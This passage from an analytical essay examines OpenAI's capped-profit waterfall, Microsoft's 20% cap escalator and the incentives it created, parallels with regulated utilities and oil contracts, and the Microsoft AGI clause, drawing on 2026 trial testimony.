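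OpenAI's finances at the time support his view. The documents that Fortune saw projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, and the company hoped for revenue of $1 billion in 2024. For Microsoft to recover its money through the waterfall, OpenAI would have had to distribute more than 17 times that revenue. Microsoft's share of the caps also looks small compared with its share of the capital, since it had put in 98% of the money for about a third of the capped claims.

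Microsoft's high cap was supposed to reward it for taking a risk, but the order of payment removed some of that risk. If all capped holders had shared every payout in proportion to their caps, Microsoft would have recovered its $13 billion only after OpenAI had distributed about $39 billion. The stage that gave Microsoft 75% of payouts cut this to $17.5 billion. Even if Microsoft's risk justified a large return, $6.08 billion may still have been too little for the nonprofit, which had supplied the staff and the technology.

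The disagreement is largely about the value of the residual, which the 2.2% excludes. If OpenAI had even a 1% chance of distributing $1 trillion, the expected value of the nonprofit's total claim from that outcome would be $7.3 billion before discounting for delay, more than its entire capped claim. But Schizer also testified that the 20% yearly increases in the investors' caps would reduce this residual.

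## What happens once the cap is reached, and whether it could be

Once every holder had received its full target redemption amount, all further distributions from OpenAI would have gone to the nonprofit. No holder is known to have reached a cap before OpenAI replaced the capped claims with shares in October 2025.

Two terms could have kept the nonprofit waiting for a long time. OpenAI was free to reinvest all its cash instead of distributing it, and from 2025 at least some of the unpaid caps rose by 20% a year.

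### Costs, staff and new money after the cap

In an ordinary company, shareholders gain when managers cut waste, and large shareholders press them to do it. If OpenAI had saved $1 billion on computing after paying off every capped claim, the nonprofit would have received the whole saving. Investors and employees would have had no financial stake in it, so the nonprofit's board would have had to watch costs alone. A charity with big plans for the money might do that well, but it needs people who can examine the company's spending. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that, as far as he knew, the nonprofit had no full-time employees until March 2026.

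Microsoft could even have gained from wasteful spending by OpenAI on Azure. Before Microsoft reached its cap, each dollar OpenAI overspent on Azure would have reduced Microsoft's distributions by 49 or 75 cents, depending on the stage of the waterfall. After the cap, Microsoft would have lost no distributions and still received the Azure revenue. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote in a July 2019 email that if OpenAI succeeded, Azure revenue would far exceed any capped return on the investment.

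Employees' units would have stopped paying once Aestas had received its $150 billion. The Aestas agreement let employees get money earlier by selling vested units in tender offers, which are organised sales to outside buyers. The company's manager decided the price, the number of units and who could take part. Because the buyers paid for the units, employees could become rich from these sales without using up any of the $150 billion. But once the cap was reached, nobody would have bought the units. To keep attracting staff, OpenAI would then have had to pay them more in cash or create new units with a new cap, and the nonprofit would have borne the cost of either.

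The agreement also allowed Aestas to buy out former employees at fair market value whenever it chose. If a former employee's units could still receive $5 million but were worth only $1 million because payment was distant and uncertain, Aestas could end that claim for $1 million. The nonprofit would benefit only if the $150 billion target fell too; otherwise, the remaining employees would have more to collect.

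A new investment of *I* dollars at a cap multiple of *m* adds *m* × *I* to the amount OpenAI must distribute before the residual begins. Microsoft's 2021 and 2023 investments together added $72 billion. Such an investment benefits the nonprofit only if it eventually raises total distributions by more than the new cap. For $10 billion invested at 6x, the increase has to exceed $60 billion.

A young company can plausibly meet that test, since without the money it might never distribute much. Coates made a similar point at the trial, according to TechYes' *John Coates, OpenAI's expert witness, is running a demolition derby* (2026). He agreed that the nonprofit would have owned more of the for-profit without outside investment, but said the for-profit would have been worth significantly less, and that he would rather have 30% of $200 billion. The argument is much weaker once the residual has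 begun. A company that has already distributed $275 billion can pay for a $10 billion project by holding back $10 billion from the nonprofit, whereas selling a 6x claim to fund it could cost the nonprofit $60 billion.

Earlier investors' claims on profits can also make it harder to raise new money. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that, as OpenAI approached a new funding round, some investors privately hoped Microsoft would give up its rights to a large share of future profits, because those rights lowered the value of newer investors' shares. Microsoft could veto any change, and its executives did not want to make one as part of that round.

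### The right to reinvest everything

In 2019 the caps looked too high to matter. Hood wrote that Microsoft's cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". By 2025 the caps looked much closer to being reached. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and by October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. Selling the whole company at that price would have covered the $275 billion in caps from the 2023 agreement, though later investors would also have had claims on the proceeds.

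Without a sale, holders depended on distributions, and OpenAI did not have to make any. The notice at the front of the Aestas agreement allowed OpenAI to spend the money on research, development and "related expenses", which can include most of an AI company's largest costs. The notice covered the cash flow of both OpenAI Global and Aestas, so the money could be spent while it was still several companies away from the employees.

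An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 listed distributions among the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much they had contributed. With 85% of the contributions, Microsoft could block a distribution, but nothing in the published terms gave it the right to demand one.

If the caps had stayed fixed in dollars, delaying payment to investors would have favoured the nonprofit. An investor who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would value $92 billion paid in ten years at only about $35 billion today. OpenAI could use the unpaid money to grow, and any growth beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. Investors therefore had good reason to ask for compensation for waiting.

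### How the escalator worked

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the compensation in his January 2023 memo to the company's board. According to GeekWire, a footnote gave an annual increase of 20% starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that the target would also rise with inflation, and that the 20% increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. Molo told the court that the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years. Four increases of 20% would bring it to $190.8 billion, or about $215 billion with inflation of 3% a year.

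The escalator raised the maximum payment to Microsoft on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much OpenAI's models were worth. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* wrongly describes it as a return that would compound as the models became more commercially valuable.

A growing cap works like a debt with interest, except that OpenAI does not have to pay it. If the unpaid balance is *B*, the yearly growth rate is *g* and the holder receives *D* at the end of the year, the new balance is (1 + *g*)*B* − *D*. The balance shrinks only if *D* is greater than *gB*. If Microsoft's unpaid balance were $92 billion and grew at 20% a year, Microsoft would have to receive more than $18.4 billion that year for the balance to shrink.

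The table shows how long it would take to pay off $92 billion at different rates, ignoring inflation.

| Microsoft receives each year | Years until it reaches its cap | Total it receives |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | Never | No limit |
| $20 billion | 14 | $277 billion |
| $25 billion | 8 | $183 billion |
| $40 billion | 4 | $136 billion |

If OpenAI paid Microsoft $15 billion a year, the payments would never reach the cap, which rises by $18.4 billion a year, and Microsoft would keep collecting for as long as OpenAI kept paying. Payments of $25 billion a year would reach the cap much sooner than payments of $20 billion, which barely exceed the yearly increase. Because Microsoft would get only 49% of each distribution, OpenAI would have to distribute about $37.6 billion a year just to match that increase. That is well above its entire 2025 revenue, before any costs.

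### Which caps grew

The sources disagree about how much of the $275 billion the escalator covered. Ithildin's *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, which summarises the court filings, gives a 20% increase only for Microsoft's $60 billion target from January 2023. It lists none for Microsoft's two older targets or for the employees' $150 billion. Reports of the board memo apply the increase to Microsoft's whole $92 billion. Molo did the same in court, and Nadella confirmed the memo's figures.

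Press reports from before the trial suggest a broader rule. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites 2023 articles in The Information and The Economist that described the 20% increase as a change to OpenAI's cap in general. A June 2024 article reproduced by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2024) says the cap for "Microsoft and other investors" would rise every year.

The $60 billion target therefore almost certainly grew, and the rest of Microsoft's $92 billion probably did too. Ithildin's summary does not say that the older targets were fixed, and Smith was describing his own company's deal to its board. The evidence of growth is weaker for the other investors and weaker still for the employees, which matters because the employees held more than half of all the capped claims.

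If only the $60 billion grew, its holder would need to receive $12 billion a year to keep it from growing. If the whole $275 billion grew, all holders together would need to receive $55 billion a year. OpenAI replaced the claims in October 2025, so at most one full yearly increase took effect.

### What the escalator did to the residual's value

Whether a 20% escalator takes value from the nonprofit depends on the discount rate, the yearly return that makes a later payment as good as an earlier one. At a 12% discount rate, $112 next year is worth $100 today. A $100 claim that grows to $120 over that year is worth about $107 today, so its holder gains from the delay. The delay does not make the company more valuable, so the gain comes out of the nonprofit's residual share.

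More generally, if OpenAI waits *t* years to pay a claim of *K* dollars, the claim's present value is *K* × ((1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*))^*t*, where *r* is the discount rate. This value rises with each year of waiting if *g* is greater than *r*, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if *g* is smaller.

Suppose OpenAI is worth $500 billion today and grows in value by 12% a year, which is also the discount rate. It distributes nothing for ten years, then distributes everything, about $1,553 billion. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars and leave out inflation, new investors and the nonprofit's own capped claim.

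| Caps that grow by 20% a year | Total of all caps after ten years | Residual after ten years | Residual's value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 275 | 1,278 | 411 |
| Microsoft's $60 billion | 587 | 966 | 311 |
| Microsoft's $92 billion | 753 | 800 | 258 |
| The whole $275 billion | 1,703 | 0 | 0 |

If OpenAI distributed the $500 billion today, the nonprofit's residual would be $225 billion. If the caps were fixed, waiting ten years would nearly double the residual's present value. Waiting would still help the nonprofit if only Microsoft's caps grew, because the other holders' fixed claims would lose more value than Microsoft's claims would gain. If every cap grew, waiting ten years would leave no residual.

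The longer the delay, the more even a limited escalator reduces the residual's value. With a twenty-year delay, the residual would be worth $239 billion today if the $60 billion grew and only $115 billion if the $92 billion did. The result also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 20%, the residual would be worth $225 billion today however long OpenAI waited, even if every cap grew. That rate is not absurd, since investors in risky young companies often want returns that high.

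### Fair pay for waiting or a broken promise

The 20% increases threatened the residual, as Schizer complained. They also raised cap multiples, which OpenAI had said in 2019 it expected to fall. Microsoft's 6x cap from 2023 would become about 12x after four increases and 37x after ten. If press reports that the rule applied generally are right, the first investors' 100x cap would become 619x after ten increases.

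The 20% applied to Microsoft's promised profit as well as to the money it had invested. A $12 billion increase in one year is 120% of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Even without annual increases, a 6x payment after ten years is a return of nearly 20% a year. If OpenAI had paid in January 2033, after eight years of increases, the $60 billion target would have grown to about $258 billion, a return of 38% a year. This is hard to explain as compensation for delay alone, since the original multiple already allowed for a long wait.

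The arrangement looks worse because Microsoft could block distributions, and the nonprofit had agreed to a term that could reward its largest investor for doing so. Microsoft could gain by delaying payment if it was confident of being paid eventually and used a discount rate below 20%. There is no evidence that it ever did this, and it had other reasons to want OpenAI to invest, since it depends on OpenAI's technology.

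*Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that OpenAI had not publicly discussed or acknowledged the reported increases to its cap. OpenAI said in January 2023 that it remained a capped-profit company, which was true, but a reader would not have guessed from this that the cap could double in four years.

The investors' best argument for an escalator, a cap that rises over time, is that OpenAI controlled when they were paid. Without one, OpenAI could spend their share of the profits on research for decades and then pay them the same number of dollars, and they could not force it to pay sooner. An escalator discourages that delay. The escalator was also not due to start until two years after the 2023 deal, and OpenAI could stop the cap from growing by paying what it owed.

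The 20% annual increase raised the most that Microsoft could receive, but Microsoft might still have received nothing. According to Bloomberg, Nadella testified that the investments had "worked out well because we took the risk". If OpenAI had a 10% chance each year of failing and paying nothing, the expected value of a claim growing by 20% would rise by only 8% a year (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Similarly, a 6x multiple is less generous if the investor thinks there is only a one-in-three chance of receiving it and would otherwise receive nothing, since the expected payment is then twice the investment.

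The escalator would also have left most of a very large fortune to the nonprofit. If OpenAI had distributed $10 trillion after ten years, the caps would have totaled 17% of it even if all of them had grown. thezvi argues that just before the recapitalization the nonprofit still held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion, which supports the view that the 2023 terms had not destroyed the residual. But the nonprofit would have benefited from a $10 trillion payout without an escalator too. The escalator would have hurt it most if OpenAI became a very successful but more ordinary company, with a few hundred billion dollars to distribute over several decades.

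Some compensation for waiting was reasonable, because OpenAI could postpone payment indefinitely. A rate tied to inflation or to the original investment would have protected investors from delay at much lower cost to the nonprofit. The 20% rate on the full cap is easier to defend as compensation for risk. In that case, its fairness depends on how likely OpenAI seemed to fail in January 2023, two months after it launched ChatGPT.

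The trial did not settle the matter. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury never reached the merits because Musk had missed the three-year time limit. In a filing shortly before the trial began, OpenAI (2026) quoted Schizer's deposition, in which he said that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 transaction. His criticism of the escalator applied to those earlier deals.

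## How a cap changes the incentives of investors, managers and staff

An investor who thinks a company will probably fail needs a high cap to make the investment worthwhile. Let *s* now be the total dollars a stake would pay without a cap. An investor who puts in *I* dollars under a cap multiple of *m* receives the smaller of *s* and *mI*.

### The lowest chance of success worth backing

Suppose an investment is all or nothing. It reaches the cap with probability *p* and otherwise pays zero, so its expected payment is *p* × *mI*. An investor who wants an average of *R* dollars back for each dollar invested will accept only if *p* × *mI* is at least *R* × *I*. Dividing both sides by *mI* gives the lowest acceptable chance of success:

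*p* ≥ *R* / *m*

An *R* of 3 corresponds to an average return of about 12% a year over ten years. The table shows the lowest acceptable chance for OpenAI's three multiples.

| Required expected multiple | 100x cap | 20x cap | 6x cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* = 2 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| *R* = 3 | 3% | 15% | 50% |
| *R* = 5 | 5% | 25% | 83% |

TechCrunch, which had suggested a cap of 10x or 20x, described the 100x cap as an incentive for investors willing to take more risk. With an *R* of 3, a 10x cap would have attracted only investors who saw at least a 30% chance of reaching it. Few people could have been that confident in March 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product and said it hoped to work out how to create a return once it had built safe AGI.

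The multiples could fall because the lowest multiple an investor will accept, *R* / *p*, shrinks as success becomes more likely. An investor with an *R* of 3 needs 100x at a 3% chance of success, 20x at 15% and 6x at 50%.

An improvement in OpenAI's chances of success can't explain the whole decline in caps, because those chances would have had to rise fivefold in the four months between the first round and Microsoft's first investment. Microsoft could also accept a lower cap than a purely financial investor because it expected to earn money from Azure. If success brought Microsoft a 6x capped return plus other benefits worth six times its investment, it would need only a 25% chance of success.

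Real investments can also return amounts between zero and the cap. If an investor sees a 20% chance of getting back five times the money, that outcome adds 1 to the expected multiple. With an *R* of 3, the investor then needs a 33% chance of reaching a 6x cap, instead of 50%.

Microsoft's 6x cap from January 2023 would have grown to almost 26x after eight yearly increases of 20%. If the payment came then, ten years after the investment, an *R* of 3 would require only a 12% chance of success. The yearly increases therefore made the deal acceptable to a far more pessimistic investor than a fixed 6x cap would have.

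### Far below the cap

As long as *s* is less than *mI*, the capped investor gains as much from an extra dollar of payouts as an ordinary shareholder with the same percentage stake.

Suppose an investor is entitled to 5% of payouts and thinks there is a 2% chance of reaching the cap. A cost saving that adds $1 billion to payouts in every outcome would be worth an average of $50 million to the investor without the cap and $49 million with it. The cap therefore reduces the investor's financial incentive to press for that saving by 2%.

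A profit cap has a much greater effect on plans that pay off only in the largest successes. If an investor reaches the cap once the company has paid out $100 billion, the investor gains nothing more when a $1 trillion success becomes a $2 trillion one. A high cap can therefore remove the reward for earning trillions while leaving investors with ordinary reasons to want more revenue and lower costs.

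When Luigi Zingales, an economist who co-hosts the Chicago Booth podcast, called a hundredfold gain an "almost infinite return", Rose Chan Loui replied that investors who cared about the 100x cap must expect OpenAI to make far more than a trillion dollars. She was right that investors would have little reason to remove a cap they didn't expect to reach, but her estimate was too high. She had assumed in her interview with Wiblin that Microsoft's cap was 100x. All the capped claims in the 2023 agreement came to $275 billion, and investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in late 2024, so they could reasonably object to the caps without expecting it to make trillions.

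### Near the cap

Like a lender, an investor close to the cap has much to lose from failure and little to gain from further success. Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave a bondholder's payment as the value of the firm or the amount of the debt, whichever is less. The formula for a capped claim is the same, with the cap, *mI*, in place of the debt.

Under the payment order assumed earlier for the 2023 agreement, Microsoft would have about $4.3 billion left to collect once OpenAI had distributed $170 billion, if the caps had not grown. OpenAI could then distribute another $9 billion, or spend that money on a project with an even chance of producing $100 billion or nothing. The distribution would pay Microsoft its full $4.3 billion. The project would pay it $2.1 billion on average, even though the project's average value, $50 billion, is more than five times what OpenAI would spend. As a capped investor,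 Microsoft would therefore be better off taking the money now.

Venture capital contracts can create the same conflict over the sale of a company. In an example from the legal blog Startup Company Lawyer (2008), investors hold preferred shares, which pay out before the founders' common shares but stop at three times the original price. The investors receive $30 million whether the company sells for $50 million or $60 million, while the common shareholders' payment rises from $20 million to $30 million. *Why Valuation is Overvalued, Part II*, an article from the law firm Farrell Fritz, points out that an investor has no reason to negotiate a higher price or wait for the company to grow when the sale price is in this range. Even if the investor expected the company to be worth 50% more in two years, waiting would add risk without increasing the investor's payment.

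Venture investors can usually escape this range by converting their preferred shares into common shares when the price is high enough. *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Sanga and Talley, 2023) models how this option changes the conflict. When a company is worth little, its preferred investors are too eager to sell because their priority payment resembles debt. When it is worth more, the prospect of conversion makes them too reluctant to sell, and the common shareholders become too eager. The conflict is worst near the value that just covers the priority payment and near the value at which conversion becomes worthwhile.

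OpenAI's capped investors had no comparable way to share in profits again after reaching their caps, since everything beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Their interest in growth would have faded as they approached their caps and would not have returned. But the escalator could offset their preference for early payment, because it rewarded waiting.

### The nonprofit's call option

The nonprofit had almost the opposite interest. If OpenAI distributes *D* dollars and the capped claims total *K*, the nonprofit's residual is *D* − *K* when *D* is larger than *K*, and zero otherwise. This is the same payoff as a call option, a right to buy something at a fixed price, which the owner uses only when the thing is worth more than that price. It is as if the nonprofit could buy all of OpenAI's distributions by paying the other holders $275 billion.

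An option is worth more when outcomes are more uncertain, because its owner shares in the gains from a very good outcome but loses no more in a disaster than in a mild disappointment. Suppose OpenAI can choose between a safe plan that produces $300 billion and a gamble with an even chance of producing $500 billion or $60 billion. The table shows average amounts in billions of dollars and, for simplicity, counts the nonprofit's own capped claim with the others.

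| Plan | Total distributions | All capped claims | Nonprofit's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 300 | 275 | 25 |
| Gamble | 280 | 167.5 | 112.5 |

The gamble reduces the average total by $20 billion but increases the average residual by $87.5 billion, so the capped holders lose $107.5 billion on average. The conflict would disappear if OpenAI were certain to distribute trillions, since the capped holders would receive their $275 billion under either plan.

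Wiblin gave a more extreme example. If OpenAI were certain to make $200 billion, the nonprofit would get essentially nothing. If OpenAI instead had a 99% chance of making nothing and a 1% chance of making $100 trillion, the nonprofit's claim would be worth about $1 trillion. He concluded that OpenAI's very uncertain prospects were good for the nonprofit's finances.

Jensen and Meckling used the same reasoning to explain why firms don't borrow nearly all their capital. Suppose an owner can choose between two projects with the same total value, one riskier than the other. The owner promises lenders the safer project, sells them bonds priced for it, and then switches to the riskier one. The bonds lose value, and the owner's equity gains the same amount. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money, with one's own liability limited to a small stake. Lenders who foresee the switch will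 pay less for the bonds from the start.

OpenAI's finances came close to the arrangement that Jensen and Meckling thought lenders would refuse. The 2023 agreement valued the nonprofit's contribution at $60.8 million, compared with $13 billion from Microsoft, yet the nonprofit had formal control and a claim to all profit left after investors received their capped returns. Investors who feared that the nonprofit would gamble with their money had reason to ask for higher caps, so the high caps may partly have compensated them for that risk.

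Companies sometimes take less risk when the theory predicts they will gamble. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) used a natural experiment in which firms' debt changed in ways they had not chosen, and found that firms reduced investment risk as they approached financial distress. The reduction was greatest among firms with short-term debt, bank loans and stricter loan conditions, which suggests that lenders can restrain risky behaviour through their contracts. Studies of other settings have found more risk-taking, so the evidence is mixed.

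OpenAI's investors lacked some of these protections. Their claims had no repayment date, and OpenAI would not have defaulted by failing to make a distribution. Microsoft could veto changes to the company's structure, but such a veto is much less useful against a risky research programme than a bank's right to call in a loan.

The nonprofit also had reasons to be cautious that the option calculation leaves out. A charity may have far better uses for its first $50 billion than for its last $500 billion. Wiblin noted that foundations trying to influence AI had found it hard to spend more than a few billion dollars well. More importantly, the nonprofit's mission was to make AGI safe and beneficial. If a dangerous project failed, the nonprofit's residual could not fall below zero, but the harm to the public could be enormous.

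A board that put the mission first would therefore refuse many gambles that increased the expected residual, although the residual gave it no financial reason to refuse them. A charity that receives the upside could have a financial interest in taking more risk than an ordinary shareholder would. This weakens the common argument that assigning the upside to a charity makes an AI company safer, even though the money would go to a better cause.

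### Does a cap reduce the pressure to race?

A cap could make investors and staff less eager to reach AGI before rival laboratories, because it limits what they gain by getting there first. The size of this effect depends on how far the first laboratory's profits would exceed the cap.

Suppose OpenAI would distribute $1 trillion if it won and $50 billion if it lost. Without caps, raising its chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $9.5 billion to its investors and staff. If caps limited their total claims to $275 billion, the same increase would be worth $2.25 billion. That is about three-quarters less, but still a strong reason to race. If OpenAI distributed only $300 billion after winning, the caps would reduce the reward by 10%.

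In the trillion-dollar example, the other $7.25 billion goes to the nonprofit, so OpenAI as a whole earns just as much by winning as it would without a cap. The cap reduces the pressure to win only if the people running the company care less about the nonprofit's money than investors would have cared about their own, or if the nonprofit uses its control to slow the company down.

Investors appear to have pressed OpenAI for commercial results despite the cap. According to GeekWire, Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders considered this necessary to justify their next investment. In January 2023, Nadella asked him when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription and said that "sooner is best". Microsoft was far below its cap and behaved as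 an ordinary investor would. These episodes do not show whether the cap changed how fast OpenAI moved, because there is no uncapped OpenAI to compare it with.

Microsoft also had a competitive motive that no cap on its OpenAI stake could reduce. In June 2019 its technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft was behind Google in training AI models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Losing to Google could hurt Microsoft's whole business, so OpenAI's technology was worth much more to Microsoft than OpenAI's profit distributions.

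OpenAI made a more direct promise about racing in its 2019 announcement, saying it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if investors then received reduced payouts or none. A cap makes such a merger easier because it limits how much investors can lose. But under the 2023 agreement that limit had grown to almost $269 billion for investors and staff combined. Microsoft, a capped investor, also had approval rights over mergers, so it could have blocked such a merger.

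A cap at one laboratory does not bind its rivals. In the Chicago Booth podcast, co-presenter Bethany McLean argued that others would keep developing AGI even if OpenAI shut down. A cap might reduce OpenAI's reward for winning, but its staff could still fear what would happen if a less careful company won. Researchers have modelled how rivals respond in a race under a pledge to donate profits.

### Managers and recruitment

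A cap affects managers only if they own capped claims. Altman owned none, so the caps did not limit his direct financial gain from OpenAI's success. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified at the 2026 trial that his stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer confronted him with a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion.

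The $30 billion valuation of Brockman's stake shows how large one manager's interest can become in a company that valuable. It dates from after the recapitalization, so it does not show what he could have received under a cap. The employees' $150 billion cap was five times that amount, and a cap shared by a whole workforce may hardly limit the few people with the largest stakes.

OpenAI at first attracted researchers without offering them equity. Chan Loui recounted in the Chicago Booth podcast that Brockman offered jobs to ten AI researchers at salaries far below those at Google and Microsoft, and nine accepted. She attributed this to their concern about how AI would be developed. The story is second-hand and dates from when OpenAI was a pure nonprofit. It suggests that a public mission can replace some pay, but it isn't evidence that a capped claim can compete with uncapped shares.

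From 2019, OpenAI could offer recruits capped units as well as its mission. Suppose a rival offers a researcher shares with a 10% chance of becoming worth $10 million and a 90% chance of becoming worthless, for an expected value of $1 million. If OpenAI offers units with the same chances but a maximum payout of $5 million, their expected value is $500,000. To match the rival, OpenAI must offer another $500,000 in salary or twice as many units. If the $150 billion target stays fixed, extra units for new employees reduce what existing employees can receive.

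A profit cap puts a company at little disadvantage in competing for staff while employees are far below their cap, but the disadvantage grows as they approach it. A researcher who values OpenAI's mission may accept the lower expected pay, but one with no preference between laboratories will not, and rivals have had a lot to offer. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was spending billions of dollars on AI resources, including talent.

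The crisis of November 2023 tested how well OpenAI's capped pay could retain its staff. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft prepared to hire them. GeekWire reports that Microsoft estimated that matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. Luciano-Adams reported that Nadella testified he did not want recruiters to hire employees away one by one.

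The cap did not stop a richer company from making such an offer. Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's offer made the threats to leave more credible and "changed the calculus for us". Employees may have acted mainly out of loyalty to Altman, so the episode does not prove that money was their main motive. But they could threaten to leave without giving up their financial prospects, which weakened the board that was supposed to put the mission before profit.

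### Evidence from other industries

Limits on returns are much older than OpenAI. British community interest companies, regulated electricity companies and oil producers all work under rules that restrict how much profit investors can keep, though none of these rules is quite like a cap multiple.

Britain created the community interest company in 2005 for businesses that serve a community purpose. Such a company can sell shares, but the law locks most of its assets into that purpose. Dividends may not exceed 35% of the profits available for distribution. The dividend on each share was also limited, at first to five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, and from 2010 to 20% of the price originally paid for the share. Britain abolished the limit per share in October 2014, after businesses and investors complained that it discouraged investment, but kept the 35% limit.

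The limit per share had the same weakness as a cap multiple, because it tied an investor's reward to the original investment however much the business had grown. The 35% limit preserves more of the incentive to grow, because shareholders can receive part of every additional pound of profit. The later growth in the number of these companies is weak evidence that the 2014 change worked, since most of them have no shareholders.

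Community interest companies differ from AI companies in scale and bargaining power. Most are small, and few could offer the hundredfold gains that might make an investor accept a high risk of failure. The law also sets the same dividend limit for all of them, whereas OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor. The British experience still suggests that a cap strict enough to matter will discourage some investors, and that a government can loosen it in response.

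Electricity regulation offers better evidence of how companies respond to a limit. Regulators commonly set prices so that a utility can recover its costs and earn a fixed percentage on its invested capital. Suppose investors require 7% a year and the regulator allows 10%. Each extra $1 billion of power plants then earns the company $30 million a year more than its investors require, even if there is a cheaper way to supply the electricity.

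Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described this incentive in 1962. *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987) summarises their argument that the utility will use more capital relative to labour than would minimise the cost of producing its output. Courville (1974), in *Regulation and Efficiency in the Electric Utility Industry*, compared a range of power plants and reported strong confirmation of this prediction. The 1987 paper lists three other studies from the 1970s that also found excessive use of capital.

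More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) used a large database of cases in which American regulators set utilities' returns. They found that allowed returns on shareholders' money were well above several measures of the cost of capital, and that each additional percentage point of allowed return was associated with 2% to 4% more capital. Utilities also chose when to ask for new rates, so their allowed returns rose faster when capital became more expensive than they fell when it became cheaper.

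A cap multiple can reward extra capital in a similar way, since each extra dollar invested at 6x raises the investor's cap by $6. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's 2019 agreement included an option to invest a second billion dollars. An investor near its cap would want to use such an option if OpenAI had plenty of money to distribute and barely needed the investment. The escalator is an even closer parallel because it raised the unpaid cap by 20% a year, much as a regulator allows a return on a utility's capital.

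A regulated utility usually has a local monopoly and little chance of failing, and the limit on its return keeps customers' prices down. OpenAI, by contrast, faced strong competitors and could have failed completely, and its caps did not restrict its prices. A utility can also earn its allowed return every year for as long as it owns the plant, whereas OpenAI's capped claims ended after full payment. The studies therefore support the idea that companies respond to the formula that limits their returns, but they cannot show how much an AI company would overspend.

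Production-sharing contracts for oil are closer to OpenAI's waterfall. The oil company pays for exploration and drilling, recovers its costs from the oil it produces, and divides the remaining oil with the state. In some contracts, the state's share rises as the company's total receipts grow relative to its total costs.

Suppose an oil company has received $1.9 billion on costs of $1 billion, and its share of profits will fall from 60% to 30% once its receipts reach twice its costs. If it spends another $100 million, it can receive $2.2 billion instead of $2 billion before its share falls. Spending that adds little to production can therefore pay for itself, especially when the contract lets the company recover the cost from the oil. India's national auditor criticised this incentive in a 2011 report on the country's oil and gas contracts. In 2016, India changed the terms for new contracts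 so that companies share revenue with the state instead of profit after costs.

OpenAI's operating costs did not raise its investors' caps, so the company could not have delayed the nonprofit's residual in exactly this way. But it could have delayed the residual by reinvesting. An oil company also typically keeps some share of production after the state's share rises, while OpenAI's investors would have gone from a substantial share to nothing once they reached their caps. A gradual reduction still gives investors some reason to care about efficiency and growth, but it also gives them part of the largest profits, which OpenAI's cap was supposed to reserve for the nonprofit.

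## Payments tied to AGI and to revenue

Besides its capped profit share, Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology and received a percentage of OpenAI's sales. For years, both depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. An AGI clause is a contract term that changes payments or licence rights once someone declares or verifies that AGI exists. The two companies rewrote theirs several times.

| Terms | Who decides | Test | What AGI changes |
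|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's licence does not cover the AGI system |
| 2023, as reported | Unclear | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | As in 2019 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Unpublished | Microsoft's revenue share, exclusivity and some research rights end |
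| April 2026 | Nobody, for payments | None, for payments | Payments continue as before |

### The original clause

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to help pay for computing power without becoming a product company. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public as a trial exhibit in 2026. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract used almost the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's 2018 charter.

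According to OpenAI's description of the arrangement, quoted by VentureBeat, the nonprofit's board, which then had six members, would decide whether OpenAI had attained AGI. Once the board decided that it had, the AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".

Some accounts describe a harsher rule than OpenAI's wording does. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, wrote that AGI would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's wording excludes only the AGI system, so Microsoft could presumably have kept selling products built on older models, though these might not have been worth much once OpenAI offered customers something far better.

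The AGI clause was meant to keep a very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. It also closed a large gap in the profit cap, which did not count what Microsoft earned from its own products. Without the clause, Microsoft could have kept earning money from AGI indefinitely after reaching its $92 billion cap.

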